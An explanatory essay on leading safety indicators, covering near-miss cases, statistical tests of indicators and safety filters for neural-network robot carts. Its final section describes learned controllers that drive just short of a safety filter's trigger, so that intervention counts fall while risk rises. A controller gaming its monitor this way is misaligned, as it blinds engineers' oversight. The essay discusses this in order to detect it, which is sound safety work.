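The lagging indicator looked very good, because no American airline had had a crash with dozens of deaths since 2009. But the encounter data had shown the danger for more than three years, and the alerts had shown it for more than thirteen. The remedy was also quick to put in place. In March 2025 the NTSB urged the aviation regulator, the FAA, to close that stretch of the route to helicopters whenever airliners were using Runway 33, and the FAA restricted it within days.

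In its 2026 final report, the NTSB listed among the causes the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to an approach path, and its failure to regularly review its routes and the available data and to act on earlier recommendations. Air traffic managers relied heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another, which kept traffic moving. No action rule required a named official to review the route after a set number of encounters, or after a single encounter that was close enough.

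### Why a near miss can look like a success

In all three cases, the earlier signals had passed without disaster. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people interpret such outcomes in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They described a manager of an unmanned spacecraft who had skipped an expert review for lack of time. In one version the mission succeeded, and in another a design fault destroyed it. In the third, the same fault appeared, but the position of the sun happened to save the mission.

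Participants, including NASA staff and students, rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and much more highly than the unlucky one, even though the manager had made the same decisions each time. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew that earlier drives had ended safely were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same information about the chance of failure.

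In later experiments, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. People who read that a house had come through earlier storms unharmed were less inclined to protect themselves from the next hurricane. When the description made clear how easily the house could have been damaged, the effect disappeared or reversed. A monthly report should therefore record "85 encounters within 1,500 feet" rather than "no collisions".

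These experiments used short, hypothetical stories, and a refinery has engineers and records that laboratory participants lack. It is rational to take some reassurance from a safe outcome when nobody knows the true risk, but a short accident-free record doesn't justify much. Ten safe start-ups are good evidence against a 20% chance of an explosion each time, but they hardly distinguish 1% from 0.1%, and a refinery should not accept a 1% chance.

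### Fixing the response before the signal comes

People who wait for a signal before deciding how to respond have to decide under pressure. For example, the reactor lid is due back during the next shift, or the helicopters have used the route for years. A written action rule settles the main questions before anyone has a reason to prefer a particular answer. It needs a limit, an owner, a deadline and someone with the authority to stop operation. The table gives invented rules for the three cases.

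| | Davis-Besse | Texas City | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Average leakage above 0.1 gallons per minute for two months in a row | Any start-up that exceeds a level or pressure limit | Any encounter within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically |
| Owner | A named engineer who does not answer for the plant's output | The refinery's head of process safety | A named FAA official responsible for the route |
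| Deadline | Find and confirm the source within 60 days | Explain the cause before the next start-up | Review the route within 30 days |
| If the owner misses the deadline | Shut down and inspect | The unit stays shut | Close the route while airliners use Runway 33 |
| Authority to stop | The owner, without approval from production managers | Any operator or supervisor during the start-up, and the owner afterwards | The tower supervisor, and the owner |

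The limit should be based on normal operation as well as on the legal maximum. At Davis-Besse, a leak rate of 0.1 gallons per minute is a tenth of the legal limit but well above what noise alone would produce in a monthly average at a plant with little leakage. Limits on how much a measurement may change also help when nobody knows the true boundary, as at Davis-Besse, where nobody knew how fast acid was corroding the reactor lid.

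The *owner* must be one person, because many people at Davis-Besse each knew part of the problem. That person should not be given extra work for raising a problem. GAO reports that Davis-Besse staff sometimes left faults out of the official system because whoever identified a fault often had to resolve it.

The deadline for finding the cause must leave enough of the lead time for the repair. The rule should also state when the cause counts as found. At Davis-Besse, the safety valves and then the flanges were plausible explanations, and both did leak. An explanation should count as confirmed only if the indicator returns to its baseline after the repair, and the deadline should keep running if it doesn't.

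The *authority to stop* has to include a standard of proof. The NRC demanded direct evidence of a leak, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted an inspection. Under the hypothetical rule, an unexplained signal at the deadline is enough to stop operations, and the people who want to keep operating have to explain it. Anyone who wants to move a sensor, silence an alarm or raise the limit in the meantime should need the owner's written consent.

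Leakage exceeded 0.1 after the restart in May 1999, so the limit in such a rule would have triggered by about late July, and the deadline would have passed in late September. FirstEnergy estimates that rapid corrosion began around the 1998 refuelling and opened a cavity about 8 inches long over four years. The cavity would have been about 3 inches long in autumn 1999 if it grew at a constant rate, or about 1 inch if its growth sped up steadily from zero. Inspectors would still have had to reach the centre of the lid, which the existing holes did not allow.

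A rule can also be triggered too often. The Washington rule would have been triggered every two weeks on average, and the Texas City rule during most start-ups. That would have been expensive, but it would have forced managers to change the operation or accept the risk in writing. If people start approving exceptions every time, the number of exceptions is also an indicator worth charting.

### The same signals where nothing happened

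In these cases, as in the disasters Rasmussen studied, investigators searched backward from a known failure. The cases can therefore show that warnings existed and that people could have acted on them, but not how often such warnings occur without an accident following.

Davis-Besse had seen similar signs before without harm. In the early 1990s, unidentified leakage reached about 0.3 gallons per minute in one fuel cycle and 0.4 in the next, both higher than the rate after the 1999 repair. Many flanges were leaking at the time. In 1992 the coolers fouled and the monitor filters clogged, but both problems ended after staff repaired leaking flanges elsewhere in the cooling system. An engineer who remembered those years had good reason to suspect a flange again.

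All six other reactors from the same manufacturer also had leaking nozzles, but FirstEnergy reports that their leaks had remained small. So one of the seven reactors developed a large cavity. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 0.4% to 58%, which is too wide to help much in predicting what would happen at the next plant.

Investigators can also choose a threshold after the fact. The NTSB's limits of 1,500 and 200 feet are sensible, but using 1,000 or 2,000 feet instead of 1,500 would have given a different count. The Washington figures alone can't show whether the airport's record was unusual without the same count, using the same limits, at other airports with busy helicopter routes.

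Suppose one plant in 100 has a corroding lid, and leakage rises at 90% of those plants and 10% of sound ones. Only about one in twelve plants with rising leakage would have a corroding lid, but that could still justify an inspection. According to GAO, the shutdown and the work needed to restart Davis-Besse cost about $640 million. If early discovery would have avoided most of that, inspecting twelve such plants would pay for itself as long as each inspection cost less than about $50 million, even before counting the risk of an accident.

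The 90% and 10% are invented, and they determine the answer. Estimating the real figures requires records from sites that had no accident as well as from sites that did.

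## Which indicators predicted accidents in statistical studies

Researchers have used records from chemical plants, oil platforms, mines, contractors and roads to measure an indicator's *predictive validity*, or how well its earlier values predict later accidents. Several indicators predict injuries or small incidents, but hardly any study has included enough major accidents to show whether an indicator predicts those too.

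### What a fair test requires

Suppose a company with 100 tank terminals wants to know whether late alarm tests predict overflows. It should compare each terminal's share of late tests in one year with its overflows in the next. If it used only test records from after the overflows, it might find that the terminals with overflows test on time, because their managers had become more careful after the overflows.

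The comparison has to include terminals that had no overflow. Suppose 8 of the 10 terminals with an overflow had tested late, and so had 72 of the 90 without one. The share is 80% in both groups, so late testing would not help predict overflows, even though it would look like a strong warning if we examined only the 10 terminals that had one.

The company must also control for exposure. A terminal that handles 1,000 transfers a year will probably have more overflows than one that handles 100. Its staff may also test late because they are busy, so late tests and overflows would be correlated even if late tests didn't cause overflows.

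Finally, the company should fix the threshold of whichever indicator passes, then test how well it forecasts the following year's overflows. If the company tries 20 useless indicators, each with a 5% chance of a significant result, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to work.

Few published studies meet all these requirements. Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes*, found 48 workplace studies published since 2010. Only five were cohort studies, which follow a group forward in time. The reviewers judged 41 of the 48 to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

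All but one of the 48 studies reported a favourable effect, but the reviewers found evidence of an effect in only 27. For example, all 15 studies of a new guideline, tool or process reported an improvement, but only three reported whether it was statistically significant. Twelve of the 48 compared records before and after a change, but a company often introduces a new tool after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

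### Safety surveys at chemical plants

Many companies ask employees how seriously their site takes safety. Psychologists call the employees' shared view the *safety climate*. A survey costs little, and employees may notice neglect that instruments don't record.

Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, matched a 2007 survey at a multinational manufacturer with its incident records for the year before and the year after. The survey had 12 statements about process safety, and the analysis covered 7,728 employees at 62 sites. The statement about good routine housekeeping was the best predictor. Sites where employees agreed with it more strongly later had fewer moderately serious releases to the environment (a correlation of −0.42) and fewer small fires (−0.44). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is a little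 under a fifth.

Most of the other statements did not predict incidents. The survey's 12 statements were each correlated with three kinds of later incident at four levels of severity, which gave 144 correlations. Only five were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the seven or so expected by chance. The correlation between housekeeping and small fires is still borderline significant after correction for 144 tests. But housekeeping had almost no correlation with fires one level more severe (−0.08), and the paper reports no adjustment for site size, although large sites could have both more mess and more incidents.

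Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, asked how long a survey stays useful. They appear to have used the same 2007 survey, since both papers report 8,198 responses, but they analysed eight different statements at 42 sites. Level 1 incidents were first-aid injuries or damage below $10,000. Level 2 incidents were more serious injuries that caused no permanent disability, or damage of up to $150,000. The table gives the share of variation in incident rates that safety climate explained after the researchers controlled for the hazard of the process, the region and other differences between sites.

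| Months of incidents counted after the survey | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 12 | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 24 | 5.4% | 0.9% |

Bergman and colleagues concluded that a safety climate survey stops predicting the more serious incidents after three months, and they advised companies to repeat it at least quarterly. A researcher who counted incidents by the year, as most do, would have found no relationship. Safety climate never explained more than 0.2% of the variation in near misses.

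The three-month figure is uncertain. The researchers interpreted any result above 1%, because 42 sites were too few for useful significance tests, and they acknowledge that they may have read too much into small fluctuations. By my calculation, the first-month result would have a p-value of about 0.02 or 0.03 on its own, but it was one of 96 such results, though many of them overlapped.

Payne, Véchot and Ashraf (2023), in *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*, surveyed 748 people in 36 departments of a second company, in the Middle East's oil and gas industry, and found that process safety climate had no predictive value. Its correlation with the next year's process safety events was 0.20, which was not significant and had the opposite sign to the one expected. The 95% confidence interval was about −0.14 to 0.50, so a relationship as strong as the earlier housekeeping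 result is unlikely here.

The way events were recorded may partly explain this result. The company often assigned an event to the department that had to fix the cause instead of the one where it happened, and it reorganised its departments several times. Employees who rated the climate higher reported slightly fewer injuries that nobody had told management about (a correlation of about −0.1). If a good climate makes people more willing to report, it adds events to the record, while possibly preventing others, and the two effects can cancel out.

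### Gas leaks offshore

Surveys have been somewhat better indicators on oil platforms. Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors (hydrocarbon leaks)*, compared the leaks that Norwegian installations reported to the regulator with answers to a questionnaire for all offshore employees. They found significant correlations between the number of leaks and safety climate. Several earlier attempts to find root causes in these data sources had been inconclusive. This makes the positive result harder to interpret, because repeated attempts make a chance correlation more likely.

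The outcome in this study was also only a precursor. A safety survey may reveal little about the defences, such as gas detectors, that keep a leak from becoming a disaster.

In a smaller Norwegian study with a clearer order of events, Kongsvik and colleagues (2011) surveyed 2,188 workers on 28 installations about safety climate and then tracked incidents for 12 months. According to *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), safety climate significantly predicted those incidents, and incidents in the 12 months before the survey also predicted safety climate. A poor score may therefore partly reflect the previous year's incidents, which the company could have looked up at less expense than a survey.

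### Do near misses predict worse incidents?

Bergman and colleagues also reported the correlations between earlier and later incident rates at their 42 chemical sites. These correlations were stronger than the survey's, though the researchers didn't discuss them as forecasts.

| Measured before or during the survey | Correlation with Level 2 incidents in the first year after | Correlation with Level 2 incidents in months 13 to 23 |
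|---|---|---|
| Level 2 incidents, previous year | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Level 1 incidents, previous year | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Near misses, previous year | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Safety climate | 0.08 | −0.10 |

A site's record of small incidents and near misses predicted its later Level 2 incidents much better than the opinions of its staff did. The rates are per employee, which accounts for some of the difference in exposure but not for differences in hazard. Near-miss rates also varied so much between sites that a few extreme values could have determined the result.

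A more serious limitation for studying drift is that the correlations could be high even if no site ever changed, because a site that runs a dangerous process will probably have more incidents of every kind, year after year. The table can help a company decide which sites to worry about, but it does not show that when a site's near misses rise above their usual level, its serious incidents will also increase.

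A study of drift needs to compare each site with its own past. Lingard and colleagues (2017) did this for one infrastructure project over five years. The numbers of safety talks, audits and observations predicted later injury rates, and injury rates predicted later changes in those activities. The study covered only one project, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

The chemical-site figures are also the closest available substitute for a test of the American Petroleum Institute's tiers. API describes Tier 4 measures, such as overdue inspections and training, as signs of weaknesses that may contribute to Tier 1 or Tier 2 events. The idea is plausible, but a few literature searches found no published test of whether a site's Tier 3 counts forecast its Tier 1 events. Outsiders would struggle to run one because, under API's *Recommended Practice 754*, the lower tiers are meant for internal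 use. A large oil company could run the test with its own records.

### Near misses and deaths in American mines

The largest study, by Yorio and colleagues, examined deaths using government records of 24,910 American mines from 2006 to 2017. Mines that reported nothing do not appear in the incident database, so the researchers added them with counts of zero. They then estimated how a mine's injuries and near misses in one year changed its odds of a fatal event in the next, controlling for hours worked.

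| Each additional event in the previous year | Change in the odds of a fatal event |
|---|---|
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 2% higher |
| Reportable injury without lost days | 4% higher |
| Near miss | 3% higher |
| Permanently disabling injury | No significant change |

These increases multiply a mine's existing risk, so ten more near misses would raise a 1% chance of a fatal event next year to about 1.3%. That change is too small to justify closing the mine, but it could help an inspector decide which of a hundred mines to visit first.

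The near-miss counts in this study are more reliable than most because federal rules require mines to report specific events, including unplanned roof falls, explosions of gas or dust, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. Even so, mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a fatal event. Reporting still seems to depend on people's attention, although the mines may instead have become more dangerous.

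The models did not control for the type of mine. Nearly half of the mines in the sample extract sand and gravel, where an underground roof fall is hardly possible. Some of the predictive power of near misses may therefore come from identifying deep mines, which an inspector could do without counting near misses. The researchers also did not test their models on later years.

The study also provides little evidence about disasters. It counted 413 fatal events, meaning years in which a mine had at least one death, and 392 of them involved only one death. The other 21 include the 2010 Upper Big Branch explosion, which killed 29 people and counts as a single event.

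### Forecasting contractors' injury rates

Oil companies often choose contractors by their *total recordable incident rate*, the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours of work. Salas and Hallowell (2016), in *Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators*, tried to predict this rate from the measures that 261 contractors took to reduce risk. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.73 for the incident rate and 0.53 for a measure of injury severity. They report that the models also fitted a new set of contractors well. None of the other studies described here reports such a check.

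Recordable injury rates are very noisy. Suppose a contractor with 250 full-time workers has a true rate of 1, so it averages 2.5 injuries a year. It will have no injuries in about one year out of 12, and five or more in about one year out of nine. A client could see the contractor's rate go from 0 one year to 2 the next even though nothing at the company had changed.

Noise also limits how accurate any forecast can be. If a share $s$ of the variation in recorded rates reflects real differences between companies, even a perfect forecast of the true rates can correlate with the recorded rates at no more than $\sqrt{s}$. A correlation of 0.73 therefore requires real differences to account for at least 53% of the variation.

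That is hard to believe in general, because Hallowell and several other researchers later reported, in 2020, that chance explained more than 95% of the variation in construction companies' recordable injury rates. This would limit any indicator's correlation with those rates to about 0.22. Both results could be right if the 261 contractors varied much more among themselves, in how hazardous their work was or how long their records were, than the companies in the later study did. Otherwise, the earlier model probably fitted some of the chance variation.

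### Why the results don't carry over to major accidents

Injuries and explosions have different causes, so a model that forecasts recordable injuries well may not help prevent explosions. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the CSB concluded that the refining and chemical industries, not just BP, typically relied on trends in slips, trips and falls instead of indicators for catastrophic failures.

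Studies of process incidents are closer to the hazard but leave out its worst outcomes. Both papers on the 2007 survey excluded Level 3 incidents, which caused deaths, permanent disability or damage above $150,000, because there were too few to analyse. The studies can therefore show only that an indicator predicts smaller incidents. Extending that result to major accidents requires assuming that small and large incidents share their causes, which is often false, as Heinrich's ratio showed.

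More data of the same kind would not solve the problem soon. Suppose a major accident happens once in every 1,000 site-years, and an indicator picks out the fifth of sites where the risk is three times as high as elsewhere. That indicator would be very useful, but researchers would need about 30 major accidents, or 30,000 site-years, to have an 80% chance of showing that it works. Collecting that much data from 42 sites would take about 700 years.

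The practical alternative is to assess each link between indicator and accident separately. A company that runs hundreds of valve tests a year can check whether late maintenance predicts failed valves. It can then use engineering analysis to estimate how a failed valve affects the risk of an explosion. This second step still relies on a model, but separating the two shows which link has been tested against data.

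### Near-crashes and hard braking on the road

Road traffic has enough accidents for researchers to compare indicators directly with crashes. According to *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), Guo and colleagues proposed that near-crashes should be used in place of crashes only if the two have similar causes and their frequencies are strongly correlated.

In the 100-Car study, published in 2006, researchers at Virginia Tech fitted about a hundred cars with cameras and sensors for a year. They recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, so including near-crashes gave them many more events to study. Later analysis found that drivers with more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes. But both counts came from the same year, so the analysis did not test whether near-crashes predicted later crashes. Most of the crashes were also too minor for a police report.

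Researchers have also used extreme value theory to estimate crash numbers from close encounters. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) compared these estimates with crash records at 12 intersections with traffic lights and found a promising relationship for right-angle collisions. The estimates for individual intersections were very uncertain because each was based on a few hours of video. The method is therefore better supported for ranking intersections than for predicting how many crashes a particular one will have.

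Hard braking data is much easier to collect. *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022) presents a model that detects hard braking from the motion sensors in drivers' phones, and reports that the detected events correlate strongly with crashes. Li and colleagues then used speed data from cars connected to Google's Android Auto to compare hard braking with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. They found hard braking on 18 times as many segments as crashes.

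After controlling for traffic, road type, ramps and lanes, Li and colleagues found that segments with more hard braking had significantly higher crash rates in both states. If they used natural logarithms, a segment with twice the hard-braking rate had about 17% more crashes per mile driven in Virginia, but only about 1.4% more in California. With 100,000 segments, even a very small effect can be statistically significant. The researchers suggest that differences in traffic, roads and driving habits may explain the gap between the states.

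The researchers' most striking example is a stretch of freeway near San Francisco where two ramps meet within about 100 metres. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and drivers there brake hard over 70 times as often as on the average California freeway. But the researchers chose this stretch for its crash rate, so it doesn't test whether hard braking predicts crashes. By the California estimate, 70 times as much hard braking would predict only about 9% more crashes.

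Li and colleagues compared hard braking in September 2025 with crashes from the years before, although the paper's title calls hard braking a leading indicator. They acknowledge that this timing limits their result to stable causes, such as the layout of a road. A planner can reasonably use hard braking to find dangerous junctions, but the study does not show whether a rise in hard braking at one junction warns of more crashes there the next year. Li and colleagues could answer that by comparing the 2025 braking data with crashes in 2026 and 2027.

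### The prevention paradox

An indicator can also fail these tests because people act on it and prevent the accidents it predicts. Suppose 20 of the 100 terminals score poorly on an indicator, and each has a 30% chance of an overflow in the next year. The other 80 each have a 5% chance. If nobody acts, we expect six overflows among the 20 and four among the 80, so the indicator clearly predicts overflows.

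Now suppose managers repair the 20 terminals, which reduces their risk to 5%. We expect one overflow among them and four among the rest. The rate is 5% in both groups, so the indicator appears to predict nothing, although it has helped to prevent half of the company's overflows. This is the *prevention paradox*, in which an indicator that prompts successful action appears not to predict accidents.

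Bergman and colleagues suggest that the company may have fixed the causes of Level 2 incidents, which would explain why the survey stopped predicting them. It may have tolerated Level 1 incidents, which the survey continued to predict for two years. This explanation fits the results well, but the researchers had no record of what the company did. An outdated survey or chance could have produced the same figures.

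The paradox is also a convenient excuse, because a useless indicator looks exactly the same. A manager who claims that early action explains a poor correlation should be able to show what the action was and when it happened. There are several ways to check:

- Use old records from a time when nobody acted on the measurement. Readings that a plant stored but never reviewed are ideal.
- Record what each repair finds. If crews find a defective alarm at 12 of the 20 flagged terminals, and at only one of 20 others chosen at random, the indicator is detecting something real.
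- Compare terminals that crews repaired early with those that had to wait. If crews can reach only ten of the 20 this year, the company can choose them by lot. We would then expect three overflows among the ten that wait and about one every two years among the ten repaired.

The last method gives the best evidence, but it is acceptable only where delay is unavoidable and the danger is modest. If managers choose which terminals to repair first, they will probably start with the worst, and the comparison will understate how well the indicator predicts accidents. For a reactor lid or a crowded flight path, the company should act on every signal and judge the indicator by what the inspections find.

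### How the indicators rank

The ranking below depends more on how well the studies met the requirements for a fair test than on the size of the effects they reported. None of the evidence in the table is strong for major accidents.

| Rank | Indicator | Strength of evidence | Outcome | Was the outcome only a precursor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier injuries and legally reportable near misses | Moderate. Yorio and colleagues had a very large sample and the right order of events, but did not control for the type of mine | Fatal events, nearly all with one death | No |
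| 2 | Contractors' measures to reduce risk | Moderate. Salas and Hallowell checked their models on new data, but the outcome is very noisy | Recordable injuries | No, but few were severe |
| 3 | Near-crashes, traffic conflicts and hard braking | Moderate for finding dangerous places, weak for forecasting. Li and colleagues measured braking after the crashes | Road crashes, many of them minor | No |
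| 4 | Earlier near misses and small incidents at chemical sites | Weak to moderate. Bergman and colleagues report high correlations, but from 42 sites of one company | Level 2 incidents | Partly: they include releases as well as injuries and damage |
| 5 | Safety climate surveys | Mixed. Some results are favourable, but Payne and colleagues found no predictive value at a second company | Gas leaks, releases, small fires and minor injuries | Mostly yes |
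| 6 | API's Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures | No published test found | Tier 1 events | Not tested |

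## Indicators for a learned controller inside a verified envelope

The industrial record provides little evidence about which indicators predict major accidents, and the record for robots driven by neural networks is much shorter. Engineers of these robots have an advantage if a verified safety filter supervises the network. The filter's safety proof depends on stated assumptions, and the robot's own sensors can measure how close it comes to violating most of them.

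### What the proof guarantees

Suppose 20 electric carts carry crates around a factory site, on paths closed to pedestrians. A neural network drives each cart at up to 5 m/s. It learned to drive by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good results. Ten times a second, a verified filter checks whether the cart could still stop before the nearest obstacle after the network's next action. If it couldn't, the filter brakes instead.

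The filter predicts the cart's motion with a simplified model. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, write the true motion of such a system as

$$x_{k+1} = \bar f(x_k, u_k) + w_k, \qquad w_k \in W,$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action and $\bar f$ is the model's prediction. The disturbance $w_k$ is everything the model gets wrong. It can take any value, as long as it stays inside the set $W$.

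For the carts, the engineers assume that the real acceleration differs from the predicted one by at most 0.5 m/s². The brakes deliver 3 m/s², so the filter relies on only 2.5 m/s². The margin is then $h = d - v^2/5$, where $v$ is the speed and $d$ is the measured distance to the obstacle minus the largest possible sensor error. At 5 m/s, the filter must start braking by the time $d$ falls to 5 m.

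The proof shows that if $h$ is not negative when the cart starts, and the assumptions hold at every moment, the cart will never touch a stationary obstacle, whatever the network outputs.

| Assumption | For the carts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance bound | Acceleration is within 0.5 m/s² of the prediction | Steeper ramps, heavier loads |
| Sensor error | Distance readings are correct to within 5 cm | Dirt on a lens, a bent mounting |
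| Actuator response | The brakes deliver 3 m/s² at once | Worn pads, a slow valve |
| Starting state | $h$ is not negative at start-up | Someone restarts a moving cart close to a wall |
| Complete specification | Hitting a stationary obstacle is the only harm that matters | A crate falls off |

If one of the first four assumptions fails, the guarantee no longer applies. If the specification is incomplete, the proof's conclusion is still true, but the cart can do harm that the specification doesn't cover.

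Engineers often have to learn the model from data, which adds another source of error. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that errors in a single estimated model undermine the filter's guarantee. Its method keeps a set of models that very probably includes the true one, and narrows the set as more data arrive. This works as long as conditions stay as they were when the data were collected. If the paths get a new surface, years of old data could leave engineers very confident in a set that excludes the true model.

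### Five signals

The carts together drive 1,000 hours a week. The table gives a formula and an invented alarm rule for each signal. $H$ counts only hours when the network was in charge and the filter was working.

| Signal | Formula | Exposure unit | Alarm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low tail of the margin | Average of the lowest 5% of hourly minimum values of $h$ | 1,000 hours | More than 20% below a fixed baseline |
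| Interventions | Rate: $N/H$. Size: $\sum \lvert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{applied}}\rvert\,\Delta t$ | 1,000 hours | A CUSUM chart for each, set to detect a doubling |
| Assumption margin | $(w_{\max} - q_{99.9})/w_{\max}$ | 1,000 hours of one-second readings | Below 20% |
| World-model violation rate | Transitions outside the predicted set, divided by all transitions | Million transitions | Any violation |
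| Fallback health | Failed brake tests, divided by all tests | Brake tests | Any failure, or average braking below 3.1 m/s² |

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most filters are binary and do nothing until the safety margin falls to a set minimum. The low tail of the margin distribution shows how close the system came to that minimum while the filter was idle.

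In the third formula, $w_{\max}$ is the largest disturbance the proof allows and $q_{99.9}$ is the 99.9th percentile of the observed disturbances. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) gives a numerical example of checking such a bound. Engineers verify a system on the assumption that a quantity in its environment stays below 0.2. The true upper bound is 0.15 at first but later becomes 0.25, and a monitor then reports that the assumption is invalid. Expressed as an assumption margin, this is a drop from 25% to −25%. If the drop were gradual, an engineer tracking the margin could act before it reached zero.

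A *transition* is a step from one state to the next, and it violates the world model if the new state is outside the set $\bar f(x_k,u_k) + W$. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) builds monitors that compare observed motion with a verified model in this way and allow for sensor error. Without that allowance, noise would be mistaken for a violation of the model. If a cart's speed readings can be wrong by 0.01 m/s, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.02 m/s. Over a tenth of a second, this makes the acceleration wrong by up to 0.2 m/s², nearly half of the permitted disturbance. Over a full second the error is at most 0.02 m/s², so the carts should use one-second transitions.

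If each cart tests its brakes every working morning, the fleet completes 300 tests in three weeks. If the brakes pass all 300, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they fail on at most 1% of demands. At 4 interventions per 1,000 hours, a 1% failure rate would mean one failed stop every 25,000 hours, or about two a year, so the fleet needs to keep testing for much longer than three weeks.

### Six releases with a steady intervention rate

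Suppose the company updates the carts' software every four weeks, and each release opens routes with slightly steeper ramps. The filter's model treats all ground as level. On a downhill ramp, gravity works against the brakes, so the cart slows less than the model predicts, and the monitor records the difference as a disturbance.

| Release | 99.9th percentile of the disturbance | Assumption margin | Interventions per 1,000 hours | Violations of the world model |
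|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 m/s² | 30% | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.37 m/s² | 26% | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.39 m/s² | 22% | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.42 m/s² | 16% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.44 m/s² | 12% | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.46 m/s² | 8% | 4 | 2 |

The assumption margin triggers an alarm first, in release 4. The violation rate triggers one eight weeks later, in release 6, and the other three signals never do.

Interventions stay at 4 because the filter calculates stopping distance from the assumed disturbance of 0.5 m/s², regardless of the actual ramp. As long as the network approaches obstacles in the same way, it reaches the trigger equally often. The low tail of $h$ stays the same for the same reason. Brake tests don't show the ramp's effect either, because the carts do them on the level floor of the depot.

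The danger has nevertheless grown. When the filter starts braking at 5 m/s, the cart stops 28 cm before the obstacle against a disturbance of 0.35 m/s², and 8 cm before it at 0.46 m/s². At 0.6 m/s², the disturbance on a ramp with a slope of about 6%, the cart would hit the obstacle at 1 m/s. The distance left after each stop would also reveal the change, but there are only four such stops per 1,000 hours, and few are on the steepest ramps.

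The disturbance has been rising by 0.022 m/s² per release. At release 4, it is three or four releases, or about 15 weeks, from the limit. By release 6, about seven weeks are left, and allowing 0.02 m/s² for sensor error would cut the margin from 8% to 4%. Suppose the engineers need six weeks to survey the ramps and verify the filter again with a bound of 0.7 m/s². An alarm in release 4 would leave them plenty of time, but an alarm in release 6 would leave them barely enough. The new filter would begin braking 5.4 m from an obstacle instead of 5 m, so the intervention rate would probably rise after the repair, even though the carts had become safer.

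Which alarm goes off first depends on the shape of the tail. A 99.9th percentile does not measure the size of the largest 0.1% of readings, or 3,600 seconds in every 1,000 hours. The steepest ramp limits how large those readings can be. If the disturbances were normally distributed, release 1 would have about 9 violations per 1,000 hours and release 6 about 1,250, so the bound would have been wrong from the start. The violation rate alarm would then go off first.

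Most violations would do no harm. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) describes a monitor that reports a broken certificate separately from a visit to an unsafe state, and the carts' log should make the same distinction. A violation is less worrying if the assumption was cautious. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) calls an assumption *safety-relevant* up to a bound $e$ if the system has at most a probability $e$ of staying safe when the assumption fails. If the model is safety-relevant up to $e_1$ and the assumption up to $e_2$, the chance of staying safe after a violation is at most $e_1 + e_2$. With values of 0.1 and 0.2, the chance of harm after a violation would be at least 70%.

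The carts' bound is far more cautious than that. It matters only if a cart meets an obstacle at the trigger distance on an unusually steep ramp. A cautious bound makes the carts safer but each violation less informative, which is a good trade as long as the engineers don't start to dismiss the violations.

### Controllers that learn where the trigger is

Engineers increasingly keep the filter on while the network learns, and results from simulation support this practice. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) trained controllers on two simulated tasks. With a filter that met the paper's strict definition of validity, there were no safety violations in either task across five random seeds, and the finished controllers performed at least as well as those from standard training methods. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that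 had to cross a grid without slipping into lava earned a reasonable reward without a filter but kept falling in throughout training, so task performance alone would not have revealed the problem.

Training with a filter also changes what an intervention count means. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter corrects an action:

$$R - \alpha \,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{applied}} \rVert^2.$$

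They chose the squared size of the correction because it worked best in their experiments and reflects how unsafe the proposed action was. In theory, the best controller under this rule never proposes an action that needs correcting. If the reward also favours speed, the best score may come from driving as close as possible to the point that triggers a correction without reaching it.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on training robots to compete against opponents, describes controllers that learn to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary overrides. That fits the prediction, but a controller that avoided overrides by staying well clear of the trigger would have the same intervention count.

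As with the peak levels in the storage tank, the distribution of the margin can separate them. Suppose the old network triggers the filter in 4 of 1,000 hours. In another 15 hours the smallest margin is below 0.2 m, and in 40 it is between 0.2 and 0.4 m. After retraining, the figures are 1, 120 and 60. The intervention rate has fallen by 75%, but there are now twice as many hours just outside the trigger as in the next band, whereas before there were fewer than half as many. At 4 m/s, a margin of 0.2 m disappears if the cart goes 0.12 m/s faster.

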